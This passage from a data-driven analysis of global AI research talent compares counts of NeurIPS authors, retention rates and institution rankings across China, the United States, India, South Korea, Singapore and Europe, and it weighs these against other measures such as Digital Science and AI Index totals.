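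Such cases get attention because they are unusual. The South China Morning Post reported that dozens of scientists and experts from all fields had left the United States and Britain for China in the first half of 2026. Most of them would have little effect on a NeurIPS count, and the newspaper didn't compare their number with the number who went the other way or turned down a Chinese offer. A trend would raise the share of foreign-trained researchers in China, but that share did not rise between 2022 and 2025.

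### Does China need them?

China trained 57% of the researchers in the sample, so it can build a large workforce without foreigners. Raising its retention rate by two percentage points would add as many people as doubling the number of foreign researchers from 118. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* that a study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford found that China now produces researchers who work on its most advanced models and have never studied, worked or published abroad.

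The large number of researchers with Chinese first degrees also means that China would have a lower foreign share than the United States even if the two countries were equally attractive. If researchers chose where to work without regard to where they had studied, 43% of those in China would have a foreign first degree, compared with 87% in the United States. The actual share in the United States is 65%, three-quarters of the expected figure, while China's is only about a fifteenth of what would be expected. The number of Chinese-educated researchers therefore explains only a small part of China's shortage of foreign researchers.

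One argument for recruiting foreigners anyway is that they bring tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by working together and seldom write down. In AI, this includes which experiments failed and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* quotes Li, the researcher at Singapore's RSIS, warning that when people stop moving between countries, "what stops moving is the tacit layer". 沈 argues that foreigners can also bring collaborators in other countries and different ideas about which problems are worth studying.

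Many ideas reach China through papers and published models, and Chinese returnees bring much of the rest. The sample includes roughly 600 returnees, about five times the number of researchers with a foreign first degree. For now, returnees give Chinese laboratories much of the experience and many of the contacts that foreigners would. But if more Chinese graduates stay in China for their doctorates, fewer will have foreign experience to bring back, and the lack of foreigners will matter more.

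## How did India, South Korea, Singapore and Europe fare?

India lost ground between 2022 and 2025, while South Korea and Singapore gained. Europe trained a smaller share of top AI researchers than before, but more top researchers work in Europe than took their first degree there.

The table shows where researchers took their first degrees, using the shares that Herald Economy published. China's growth pushed most other countries' shares down, so the last two columns leave out everyone with a Chinese first degree.

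| First degree from | All researchers, 2022 | All researchers, 2025 | Without Chinese-trained, 2022 | Without Chinese-trained, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19.8% | 13.3% | 36.9% | 31.2% |
| Europe | 7.2% | 6.4% | 13.4% | 15.0% |
| India | 6.2% | 4.0% | 11.5% | 9.4% |
| South Korea | 4.8% | 5.7% | 8.9% | 13.4% |

India's share fell even among researchers trained outside China, so China's growth can't explain the whole decline, though it can explain Europe's. India's decline is also far too large to be sampling error, but Europe's could easily be, and South Korea's rise is a borderline case.

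If the shares apply to all authors, the number of Indian-trained authors still rose from about 600 to 1,000, while NeurIPS as a whole grew 2.6 times. The number trained in South Korea rose from about 500 to 1,500. South Korea has less than 4% of India's population, yet by 2025 it trained more NeurIPS authors than India did.

### How many researchers does India keep?

Ma and Yang's main text doesn't give India's retention rate, inflow or outflow for 2025, but the published counts imply a net loss of at least 135 or so researchers. About 411 of the sampled researchers took their first degree in India. Fewer than 271 must work there, since India isn't among the six largest workplaces on Herald Economy's list, and Singapore, in sixth place, has 271.

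India's real loss is probably much larger. MacroPolo found that nearly all Indian-trained researchers worked abroad in 2019, but one-fifth worked in India in 2022. Paulson Institute's *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World's Best and Brightest* (2024) repeats the one-fifth figure. If the rate was still one-fifth in 2025, about 80 of the 411 worked in India and about 330 abroad, more than twice the American outflow of 155.

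In November 2026 the Hindi newspaper Dainik Jagran covered the study in an article, *AI टैलेंट की जंग*, which described India as behind on almost every measure and unable to keep its best researchers. One of its examples was Anima Anandkumar, a graduate of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras who works at Caltech on AI methods for simulating physical processes.

Such careers help explain why no Indian institution made the study's top 30 in either year. The ranking counts researchers where they now work or study, so an IIT Madras graduate who is now at Caltech counts toward Caltech, not IIT Madras.

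According to the Carnegie Endowment study, "the share of Indian talent working in the United States fell as well". This could mean that Indian-trained researchers became less likely to work in America, or that they now make up a smaller part of the American workforce. The second could happen without any change in behaviour. If half of Indian-trained researchers had worked in the United States in both years, they would have made up 6.7% of the researchers there in 2022 and 5.8% in 2025, only because India trained a smaller share of the researchers at the conference. On that reading, the decline is weak evidence that America has become less attractive to Indians or harder for them to enter.

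### Why Indian researchers leave

India has many open jobs in AI. The staffing company TeamLease Digital estimates that the country has one qualified engineer for every ten open jobs in generative AI, according to the trade publication AI Spectrum India (2026). In a ManpowerGroup survey, 82% of Indian employers reported trouble filling posts, against 72% worldwide. But most of the demand in AI is for people who apply existing models. AI Spectrum India distinguishes these workers, whom India trains in enormous numbers, from the few who train base models or publish work that others build on.

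People who want to do the second kind of work have reasons to go abroad. Industry experts told CNA, in *'Diaspora talent is an accelerator'* (2026), that India trails the United States in pay, research funding and cutting-edge work. Business Standard's *Can India Retain Its AI Talent?* (2025) gave much the same reasons and put India's share of global AI patents at 0.23%. Private investors put $4.09 billion into Indian AI in 2025, according to TechStory, far less than they put into AI in the United States or China.

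India's low retention rate partly reflects how people become NeurIPS authors. Many first publish as doctoral students, so an IIT graduate who stays for a software job in Bengaluru will probably never appear in the study, while a classmate who leaves for a doctorate at Stanford may well appear. The World Economic Forum's *The future of jobs in India* (2025) reports that a third of top IIT graduates emigrate, compared with the four-fifths of Indian-trained NeurIPS authors who worked abroad in 2022. The two groups aren't directly comparable, but one would expect such a wide gap if people often go abroad before becoming top researchers.

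More doctoral places with good funding could therefore help India by turning some graduates who now stay out of research into NeurIPS authors, and by keeping some who would otherwise leave the country.

### What India has done

The government's main programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. It subsidises computing power, supports Indian AI models and pays for fellowships, including some for doctoral students. The Skill India Digital Hub offers online training to a much wider range of workers. It may ease the shortage of engineers, but it is unlikely to produce many NeurIPS authors.

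Other Indian measures aim more directly at researchers. Since 2018, the Prime Minister's Research Fellowship has paid selected doctoral students at the IITs and other leading institutions 70,000 to 80,000 rupees a month, somewhat under $1,000. IIT Hyderabad opened an undergraduate degree in AI in 2019, the same year China approved its first 35 such degrees. The VAIBHAV fellowship, which began in 2023, brings scientists of Indian descent to Indian institutions for a month or two each year. These visitors may pass on ideas and contacts, but they would still count as working abroad.

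The IndiaAI Mission came too late to affect the 2025 figures much, because authors submitted their papers only 14 months after the cabinet approved it. India also has gaps besides money for computing. *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (Suri, 2025), a Carnegie India paper, identified talent, data, and research and development as the areas that India needed to work on. The debate resumed in June 2026. Outlook India's *Can India Win the AI Race?* (2026) described a political controversy after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, criticised India's AI summit.

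Some Indians want their country to copy China by drawing on Indian professionals abroad, as Business Standard's *Bringing India's best and brightest home* (2026) argued in October. China's experience only partly supports this, because most of the researchers China kept never studied abroad.

### Signs of a return to India

CNA reported in September 2026 that more technology workers are returning to India from the United States, partly because of uncertainty over immigration and new opportunities at home. *For Indians, Silicon Valley's lure is fading with AI layoffs* (Bhattacharya, 2026) described elite Indian workers planning the same move. Both articles cover the technology industry in general, and the returns they describe came after the 2025 count.

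The Boston Consulting Group's *Top Talent Tracker, Q2 2026* (2026) found that people moving to India for science and engineering jobs came mainly from the United States, Britain, the United Arab Emirates and Canada. BCG took this as a sign that most were Indians returning home. If so, any researchers among them who took their first degree in India would raise India's retention rate but not its inflow.

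Carnegie China found that India's share of top AI researchers fell by 2.2 percentage points, whereas an earlier BCG report found that its share of global AI talent rose by 1.9 points, according to Lokmat Times' *India emerges as key winner as global talent migration declines 8.5% YoY*. Both can be right, because BCG tracks skilled professionals and their career moves, while Ma and Yang count researchers with papers at one conference. India could be gaining AI engineers while its share of leading researchers shrinks.

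Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 also counts a broader group. It ranked India second in the world with 50,460 AI authors and inventors, behind the United States with 220,520, according to The Mainstream's *India ranks second in global AI talent pool* (2026). Germany came third. Because China is not in the top three, the ranking must cover Chinese researchers poorly, so India's second place means little. The index also found that India had the largest net outflow of AI talent in 2025, ETV Bharat reported, which agrees with the NeurIPS figures. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025) described a report predicting that India would go from losing AI talent to gaining it, but Carnegie China's published findings do not show that happening yet.

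### Doubtful figures under MacroPolo's name

In June 2026 the Indian news site NewsBytes reported that 80% of Indian-trained researchers go to the United States. The number appears to come from the website at MacroPolo's old archive address, which is not a reliable source for MacroPolo's data. For 2022, MacroPolo itself found that about 80% of Indian-trained researchers worked outside India, in all countries combined.

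The site's figures for China are far lower than those from MacroPolo and Carnegie China. Its page *The Global AI Talent Tracker* reports that 11% of researchers educated in China still work there, down from 16% in 2019. MacroPolo's first edition gave 34% for 2019, and Carnegie China gives 57% for 2022 and 69% for 2025.

The site's numbers also conflict with one another:

- The tracker page puts the share of researchers educated in China at 38%, while the front page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, puts it at 47%.
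- On the tracker page, 72% of all Chinese-educated researchers work in the United States. In an article on the same site, *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing* (2024), 72% is the share of those who leave China.
- The tracker page describes a count of every author at three conferences that together accepted 9,087 papers, but it arrives at only 4,622 people. NeurIPS 2025 alone had 25,677 authors.

The article is dated November 2024 and credited to MacroPolo, and it reuses most of the title of Joy Dantong Ma's 2019 analysis. But in July 2025, MacroPolo's archived site listed items from October 2024 and January 2025 and nothing in between. Any "MacroPolo" figure of 11% or 72% is worth checking against the editions MacroPolo published before it closed.

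Sources differ on India's share of top AI researchers in 2022. Business Standard reported in 2025 that the share had fallen from 12% in 2019 to 7% in 2022, while Carnegie China puts the 2022 figure at 6.2%. The newspaper may have used MacroPolo's separate ranking of the top 2% of researchers. MacroPolo also found that India's share was already falling before 2022.

### South Korea

South Korea kept 77.2% of its graduates who publish at NeurIPS, the second-highest rate in the study, after the United States. The 487 researchers working in the country made up 4.7% of the sample. KAIST, a science and technology university in Daejeon, rose from 15th to third among institutions.

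Korean newspapers focused on the rankings. Segye Ilbo's *최상위 AI 인재, 美보다 中 택했다… 한국은 4위로 부상* (2026) reported in its headline that South Korea had risen to fourth. It came fourth only because the study treats Europe as one place. South Korea was almost certainly third among individual countries, since a European country would have had to employ more than two-thirds of the researchers in Europe outside Britain to beat it.

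KAIST's third place in the ranking of institutions reflects the people who study or work there now, wherever they took their first degrees. Herald Economy explained that the ranking goes by authors' current affiliations, which must be right because Google led it in 2022 and doesn't award degrees. However, ZDNet Korea's *AI 인재 중국으로 몰린다* (2026) called KAIST the third-largest producer of AI talent, and Ma and Yang use similar words.

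South Korea loses more researchers than it gains, which neither ZDNet Korea nor Herald Economy mentioned. About 586 people in the sample took their first degree there, roughly 100 more than work there. The retention rate implies that some 134 had left and only about 35 had come from elsewhere. Foreign-trained researchers thus make up about 7% of the researchers working there, compared with 2.8% in China and 65% in America.

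South Korea's government has tried to give graduate students a reason to stay. In 2024 it launched the National AI Research Lab, which brings together 45 professors' laboratories at KAIST, Korea University, Yonsei University and POSTECH. The lab includes more than 200 master's and doctoral students, and 19 professors from abroad work with the Korean teams. In *연구가 깊어지는 곳에 인재가 모인다* (2026), a column about the project for ZDNet Korea, the lab's director, Kim Kee-Eung, argues that a country can buy computing power and data, but that people stay only where they have hard problems to work on. The lab studies cheaper ways to train models, AI for robots, and generative models that are consistent with the laws of physics. Its professors chose basic research because South Korea can't match the largest countries' computing power and capital.

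Kim has an interest in presenting the lab as a success, and the lab can explain only a small part of the 2025 result. If the sample is representative, about 1,200 NeurIPS authors worked in South Korea that year. Even if all the lab's students had published at NeurIPS, they would have made up about a sixth of that group. An older policy fits the timing better. In 2019 the government chose KAIST, Korea University and Sungkyunkwan University to open specialised graduate schools of AI, whose first doctoral students would have been publishing by 2022 and graduating by 2025. Military service may also keep some men in the country, because a limited number of doctoral students at Korean universities can do research to fulfil their service. Ma and Yang didn't test any of these explanations.

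The size of South Korea's gain is also uncertain because there are two versions of the 2022 data. Its share of top AI researchers by origin rose by 3.7 percentage points from the 2% reported in 2024, but by only 0.9 points from Carnegie China's revised 2022 figure.

### Singapore

Singapore had 271 researchers, or 2.6% of the sample. With a population of about six million, it had roughly 45 per million inhabitants, compared with about 10 in the United States and 3 in China. The National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th among institutions, and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th.

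Singapore recruits many of its researchers from abroad. Its universities teach in English, and the Singapore International Graduate Award funds foreign students' doctorates there. Since 2023 a five-year work pass has let top earners and people with outstanding achievements change jobs without reapplying. In the same year the government set a target of 15,000 AI practitioners, about three times the number then, although most would not be researchers.

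Many of Singapore's researchers probably come from China. About 600 of the Chinese-trained researchers in the sample worked outside both China and the United States, and Singapore is close to China, has many Mandarin speakers and has strong universities. Ma and Yang don't break down Singapore's workforce by origin in their main text.

### Europe and Britain

Ma and Yang write that Europe "has continued to falter" and point out that ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford dropped out of the ranking of institutions. They also found that Europe had become a slightly more attractive place to work since 2022.

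The study doesn't make clear whether Europe includes the United Kingdom. Its list of workplaces has separate entries for Europe, with 706 people (6.9%), and the United Kingdom, with 312 (3.0%), but the study counts Oxford as a European institution. Together, Europe and the United Kingdom have 1,018 people, or 9.9% of the sample, about twice as many as work in South Korea.

The definition of Europe also affects its retention rate of 60.1%. If Britain is counted separately, a graduate of a Munich university who joins Google DeepMind in London has left Europe, which lowers the rate. Counting a move from Munich to Paris as staying raises the rate, whereas a move of the same distance in Asia could count as leaving a country. Europe's rate is therefore only roughly comparable with South Korea's 77%.

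Europe gained researchers overall, whether or not Britain is counted as part of it. About 658 people in the sample took their first degree in Europe, while 706 work there even excluding Britain. If the data treats Britain separately throughout, about 263 European-trained researchers had left and 311 researchers from elsewhere had arrived. About 44% of Europe's researchers would then come from outside, a far higher share than in China or South Korea.

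The ranking of institutions is a poor guide to Europe's strength because it favours countries whose researchers work at a few institutions. Singapore has only a few research universities, so 271 researchers were enough to put two of those universities in the top 20. Britain has more researchers than Singapore, but they work at a larger number of institutions.

The number of Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors working outside both China and the United States probably rose from about 530 in 2022 to 1,500 in 2025. A smaller share of Chinese-trained researchers are leaving China, but the number rose because China trained so many more. Britain and the rest of Europe therefore had more of these researchers to compete for. City AM, however, reported that fewer were leaving China and presented the country's rising retention as a problem for Britain, which has long relied on researchers from abroad.

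In May 2025 the European Commission announced €500 million to attract researchers from abroad over three years. Authors submitted their NeurIPS papers that month, so any effect would show only in later counts.

### The combined share of the United States and China

Ma and Yang write in their introduction that America and China have moved further ahead of other countries in both training and attracting top researchers. The evidence is stronger for training, where the two countries' combined share of first degrees rose from 66.1% to 70.7%, entirely because of China.

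Their combined share of workplaces rose only from 73.5% to 74.8%, which could be due to chance. The 2022 total was about 70% in the workplace figures that newspapers reported in 2024, and compared with that total, the increase would be clear.

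## Do other counts of AI researchers agree?

Other counts also show that China has gained quickly on the United States, but they differ on whether it is ahead and by how much. One database of everyone active in AI research lists more than three and a half times as many people in China as in the United States. China's lead is smaller among NeurIPS authors, at about 1.2 to 1. The United States still had slightly more of the most-cited papers of 2024.

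### The Economist's count of the same conference

The Economist separately analysed the 2025 conference and counted 2,152 first authors in China and 1,810 in the United States. The person listed first on a machine-learning paper has usually done most of the work and is often a doctoral student.

Ma and Yang's list in the Carnegie Endowment study can include every author of a paper, so a country with larger research teams gets more top researchers from the same number of papers. Counting only first authors removes this possible distortion. China still has 1.19 first authors for each one in the United States, the same ratio as in Ma and Yang's sample, which suggests that long author lists did not produce its lead.

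The first-author count also seems to cover nearly the whole conference. Its 2,152 people in China equal 37% of the 5,823 accepted papers, matching the share of top researchers in China that City AM reported in its article on The Economist's data. Papers list where their authors work, so gaps in OpenReview profiles should matter much less here. This is the best evidence so far that China's lead is not an artifact of Ma and Yang's 40% sample.

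Both counts may overrepresent students, who are the first authors of many papers and are more common among researchers in China. A count of all 25,677 authors could therefore show a narrower Chinese lead.

The table compares the two analyses. It divides The Economist's first-author numbers by 5,823 to get shares.

| | The Economist | Carnegie China |
|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 37% | 40.6% |
| Work in the United States | 31% | 34.2% |
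| First degree from China | 51% | 57.4% |
| Retention rate of Chinese-trained researchers | nearly 70% | 69% |

The Economist's first three figures are all about a tenth lower than Carnegie China's, while the retention rates match. This could be because The Economist's totals include people it couldn't trace, while Ma and Yang left such people out, or because The Economist found more researchers in the rest of the world. In either case, the comparison between China and the United States stays almost the same.

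The Economist's data are weaker evidence about change over time. City AM compared the 2025 share of researchers originally from China with a 2019 share of 29%, the same figure MacroPolo published for that year. The 2019 figure probably came from MacroPolo, so the comparison doesn't independently confirm how fast China's share has risen.

### AI World's ranking of institutions

*From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), a study for AI World, which tracks the AI industry and research, analysed every accepted paper. It counted each institution once per paper. Three Tsinghua authors on one paper therefore add only one to Tsinghua's total, while an author with both a university post and a company job can add one to each employer's total.

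Tsinghua ranked first, Google second and Peking University third, according to KrASIA, while Ma and Yang's ranking put Peking University first and Google seventh. The difference in Google's rank could come from missing profiles among company researchers or from counting papers instead of people.

Suppose a company has one author on each of 100 papers, and a university has five authors on each of 40. The company leads by 100 to 40 if we count papers, but the university leads by 200 to 100 if we count people and all the authors are different. Companies whose staff join many papers led by university students will therefore do better in AI World's ranking. This makes Google's position weaker evidence of a flaw in the Carnegie China sample than it first appears.

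The two analyses agree in other ways. Both put a Beijing university first. Ma and Yang reported the rise of KAIST, the National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University, and Praas and colleagues named the same three among the institutions that stood out beyond China and the United States. Praas and colleagues also named the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which opened only in 2019.

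For the national totals, The Economist's count is a better check than any ranking of institutions.

### Counts of everyone who publishes AI research

China's lead is much larger in databases that cover AI research as a whole. Daniel Hook, chief executive of the research technology company Digital Science, analysed one of these, the company's Dimensions database. He found 30,000 active AI researchers in China, and 156 Chinese institutions that each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024, according to *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025).

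In November 2026, ifeng reported newer Digital Science totals of 51,000 active researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. The Chinese total is 70% higher than the one from July 2025. Some of that increase may be real growth, since the number of NeurIPS authors in China nearly quadrupled in three years, but a change in definition could also have contributed.

A broad count should favour China more than NeurIPS does, because it includes the many people who publish in less selective places. But Digital Science's American total looks too low. If Carnegie China's shares apply to all NeurIPS authors, about 8,800 of them worked in the United States in 2025 and 10,400 in China, equal to 63% of Digital Science's count for the United States and 20% of its count for China. It is hard to believe that nearly two-thirds of active AI researchers in America had a paper at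 one conference in one year. Digital Science may define "active" in a way that leaves out people who publish only occasionally, which could affect the two countries differently. The ratio of 3.6 to 1 is therefore less reliable than the finding that China has more researchers.

Counts of papers support that finding. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes yearly statistics on the field. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that China accounted for 17.8% of AI publications in 2024, Europe for 11.1% and the United States for 7.3%, so China published about as much as Europe and the United States together. Ellis reported a similar result from Dimensions, where China's output matched that of the United States, Britain and the European Union combined.

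The agreement is useful because the two sources define AI very differently. Digital Science counted 60,000 AI publications in 2024, while the AI Index counted about 258,000 from another database, OpenAlex. The AI Index counts only English-language publications, which probably lowers China's share.

The AI Index's publication shares are incomplete, though, because OpenAlex had no country for 39.3% of the 2024 publications. That percentage rose sharply, which Stanford HAI thinks is probably due to changes in the database's coverage. The American share fell by about 3 percentage points that year, but some of the missing publications may be American. Excluding publications with no country would put China at about 29% and the United States at 12%, which assumes that the gaps affect all countries equally.

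An office of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization and the data company Dongbi analyzed high-quality AI publications from 2015 to 2024 and still found more talent in the United States. TMTPost's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025) reported that China was closing in but had not caught up. The long period may explain some of the difference from Carnegie China's result, since in 2019, halfway through it, American institutions had more than five times as many NeurIPS authors as Chinese ones.

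### The AI Index's totals leave out China

Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) seems to contradict the Carnegie Endowment study. It says the United States has the most AI researchers and developers of any country "by far". The claim is based on the AI Index ranking that put India second to the United States, which had 220,520 AI authors and inventors.

Those data come from Zeki, a company that identifies people by their AI research, datasets and models. The data don't cover China. The full AI Index chapter says so, but its online summary repeats the claim about American talent without mentioning the gap. Tech.co also noted that Zeki's own report, which covered about 800,000 people in 115 countries, left out China. The United States may have more AI talent than China under Zeki's broad definition, but data that leave out China can't show that.

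Zeki also counts a much larger and more varied group than the authors at one conference. Its US total is about 25 times the estimated number of NeurIPS authors in the country, and only 42% of the people it counts have a doctorate. A country could easily lead by Zeki's count and still trail in conference authors.

Zeki's migration figures are more useful, even though they leave out China. They show the United States still gaining people in 2025, but its net flow had fallen to 26.0 from a peak of 324.6 in 2022. These appear to be monthly averages, which would mean a gain of roughly 3,900 people a year at the peak and 310 in 2025. Tech.co said the country had reached the break-even point, where about as many people leave as arrive.

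Zeki's figure seems to conflict with Carnegie China's, which shows a US net gain of 2,145 researchers in a much smaller group. But Carnegie China's figure reflects moves made over decades, while Zeki's covers only recent ones.

News reports often quote an 89% fall since 2017, which comes from the same data. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) described this as fewer researchers and developers moving to the United States, but its chart shows arrivals minus departures. The fall could be due to fewer arrivals, more departures or both, and each would need a different explanation.

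Zeki also found a small net outflow from Singapore in 2025, although the country's universities had risen in Carnegie China's ranking. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a country's universities can do better at NeurIPS while its wider AI workforce loses people.

### Does the United States still lead among the very best?

NeurIPS accepts thousands of papers, so its authors include leaders of the field and students who helped with one experiment. The United States has done better in counts of smaller groups, but most of those counts are older than the Carnegie Endowment study.

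Counting only researchers with oral presentations gives a smaller group. NeurIPS chooses a few accepted papers for talks, while most others are presented as posters. In an early analysis, MacroPolo treated the 113 researchers whose papers were chosen for talks at the 2018 conference as the top 1% of AI researchers. With so few people, a single research team could change a country's share by several percentage points.

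MacroPolo's later tracker also reported results for roughly the top 2% of researchers. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, reports that 35% of this group had first degrees from American universities in 2019 and 10% had them from Chinese ones. Sheehan and Zhuang noted that among all NeurIPS authors that year, more already had first degrees from Chinese universities (29%) than from American ones (20%).

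By 2022 the American share of the top 2% had fallen by 7 percentage points to about 28%, and the Chinese share had risen by 16 points to about 26%. In three years China had almost caught up with the United States as a source of the very best researchers.

The United States had a larger lead as a place to work. MacroPolo called it "far and away the leading destination" for the top 2% in 2022. EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration*, a secondary source, puts the American share of that group at 57%. Among all NeurIPS authors that year, the American share was 42% in the figures first published and 46.4% in Carnegie China's revised version.

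Ma and Yang don't give results for a top 2% in their main findings, so it isn't clear whether that lead survived to 2025. They could check quite easily, because they already know where thousands of NeurIPS authors work and the conference publishes its list of oral presentations.

Citations are another way to identify influential work. The AI Index lists each year's 100 most-cited AI publications and credits each country on a paper once, so the country totals add up to more than 100.

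| Publications in the yearly top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

The American lead shrank from 31 papers to 5, mostly because the American total fell. China's total barely changed until 2024. Company papers in the top 100 also fell, from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. If many of the missing papers would have come from American companies that now publish less, part of the American decline reflects reduced disclosure rather than reduced research ability.

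Even the remaining American lead depends on whether Hong Kong is counted with China. The AI Index lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 of the top 100 papers in 2024. Some of these probably also had authors in mainland China, but if at least six did not, China and Hong Kong together would have had more top papers than the United States. The list can also change as newer papers collect citations.

The 2025 conference awarded too few prizes to show much. According to Praas and colleagues, researchers from Princeton, the University of Washington and Alibaba's Qwen team led the three best papers, so two of the three came from American universities. By contrast, ifeng claimed in its headline that the strongest papers all came from China. The article's main example was the paper on deep residual networks by Kaiming He and colleagues, which Nature found to be the most-cited research paper of this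 century.

Even that example is ambiguous, because the team wrote the paper at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. The paper would count toward China if papers are sorted by location, and toward the United States if they are sorted by company headquarters.

### Which findings hold across methods?

The table runs from the broadest groups to the narrowest. The last column gives the Chinese figure for every one in the United States.

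| Source and year | What it counts | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Science, reported 2026 | Active AI researchers | 51,000 | 14,000 | 3.6 |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 | Share of AI publications | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 | Share of citations to AI publications | 20.6% | 12.6% | 1.6 |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2025 | NeurIPS authors with known histories | 4,174 | 3,514 | 1.2 |
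| The Economist, 2025 | NeurIPS first authors | 2,152 | 1,810 | 1.2 |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 | 100 most-cited publications | 41 | 46 | 0.9 |

China's advantage shrinks as the standard for inclusion gets stricter. The counts cover different years and use different methods, so the exact ratios matter less than the order. Age may explain part of the pattern, because China's researchers are more often students, and established groups tend to produce more of the most influential work. American papers may also get more citations because their authors are better known abroad.

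The best-supported finding is that China has gained on the United States. This holds for NeurIPS authors, for the top 2% by country of origin and for the most-cited papers, and it doesn't depend on Carnegie China's sample. China is also clearly the largest source of NeurIPS authors, although its share could be closer to 51% than 57%.

China's lead as a place to work depends more on which researchers are counted. Two separate analyses found that China led at NeurIPS 2025, and broader counts show a larger lead, but the United States led in the latest available figures for the most selective groups. "China has more NeurIPS authors" is therefore a safer summary than "China has more of the world's best AI researchers".

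The Economist's figure supports the retention rate of about 69%, but both figures come from the same conference. Evidence from outside that conference covers only narrower cases. For example, the Hoover Institution (2026) found that over half of 356 DeepSeek authors had never had an affiliation outside China. Zeki's data support the finding that the United States still gains researchers overall, but not the size of the gain. So far, only Carnegie China's sample supports the 30-to-1 ratio.

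## Does a lead in conference authors mean a lead in AI?

A lead in conference authors has not meant a lead in AI so far. More NeurIPS authors work in China than in the United States, but in late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest models.

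In their Carnegie Endowment study, Ma and Yang call the US-China contest over AI models "essentially a proxy competition for talent", because elite researchers drive advances in models. They borrow a description of AI from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who divides it into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. They argue that US-China competition is most visible in models, where Chinese open-weight releases regularly come close to the latest American ones.

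A lead in NeurIPS authors would mean a lead in models only if those authors built the models, or at least resembled the people who do. Their number would also have to outweigh differences in computing power and money.

### Universities at the top of the ranking

Ma and Yang's ranking of institutions gives some reason to doubt that NeurIPS authors and model builders are the same people. Herald Economy published the top ten institutions for both years, ranked by authors' affiliations.

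| Rank | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | Peking University |
| 2 | Tsinghua University | Tsinghua University |
| 3 | MIT | KAIST |
| 4 | Stanford University | Shanghai Jiao Tong University |
| 5 | Carnegie Mellon University | MIT |
| 6 | Microsoft | Stanford University |
| 7 | Meta | Google |
| 8 | Peking University | University of Science and Technology of China |
| 9 | University of California, Berkeley | Zhejiang University |
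| 10 | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |

Three companies were in the top ten in 2022, but only Google remained in 2025. Neither list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, or the Chinese model makers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Anyone using the 2025 ranking to guess which organisations had the best models would get nearly all of them wrong.

Companies do better in research closer to the leading models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Google and Microsoft published the most, followed by Tsinghua, Meta and Stanford. But companies still accounted for only about 22% of the papers, while universities accounted for about 74%.

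NeurIPS covers much more than foundation models. Ma and Yang say its authors work on a broad range of problems, including how to compress models and make them cheaper to run. Such work can be valuable even if the people doing it have no connection to a leading lab.

### Did companies lose researchers or publish less?

The leading American labs were hiring quickly while companies fell in the ranking. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported Zeki data showing that research and advanced-engineering staff had grown since 2022 by about 27% a year at Google DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. At those rates, over three years, Google DeepMind's staff in these roles would double and OpenAI's would increase nearly eightfold.

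Even DeepMind, the lab in Nolan's headline, was still growing. It hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki described a net loss in language and multimodal models because these specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners. But with two joiners for each leaver, about 31 specialists would have arrived for every 19 who left. DeepMind's expertise shifted towards other fields, but it probably didn't lose language-model researchers overall.

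Google may have fallen in the ranking partly because its staff grew more slowly than the number of NeurIPS authors, which rose 2.6-fold between 2022 and 2025. A lab that doubled in size over that period would have a smaller share of authors even if its researchers published as often as before. Incomplete OpenReview profiles may have lowered Google's rank further.

Google's researchers also seem to publish less per person. Google Research's *Google at ICML 2022* (2022) reports over 100 papers at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and its *Google at ICML 2025* (2025) reports over 140. The later total includes DeepMind, but the earlier one may not, since DeepMind (2022) announced its 47 papers for that year's NeurIPS separately. If the 2022 total left out about 40 DeepMind papers, the combined total didn't grow.

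At ICLR, a third major conference, Google had over 125 papers in 2025 and over 95 in 2026. These are rounded figures from company announcements, so small differences mean little. Still, they show no increase comparable to the doubling of DeepMind's staff, although some of that doubling may come from Google merging another of its research teams into DeepMind in 2023.

DeepMind has deliberately made publishing harder. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The lab holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper is worth releasing. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general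 use now," said one researcher quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), referring to the network design behind today's language models, which Google published in 2017. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

An embargo mostly delays papers, but a delay can make a paper miss a conference. A paper ready in January 2025 but held for six months would have missed the NeurIPS deadline in May.

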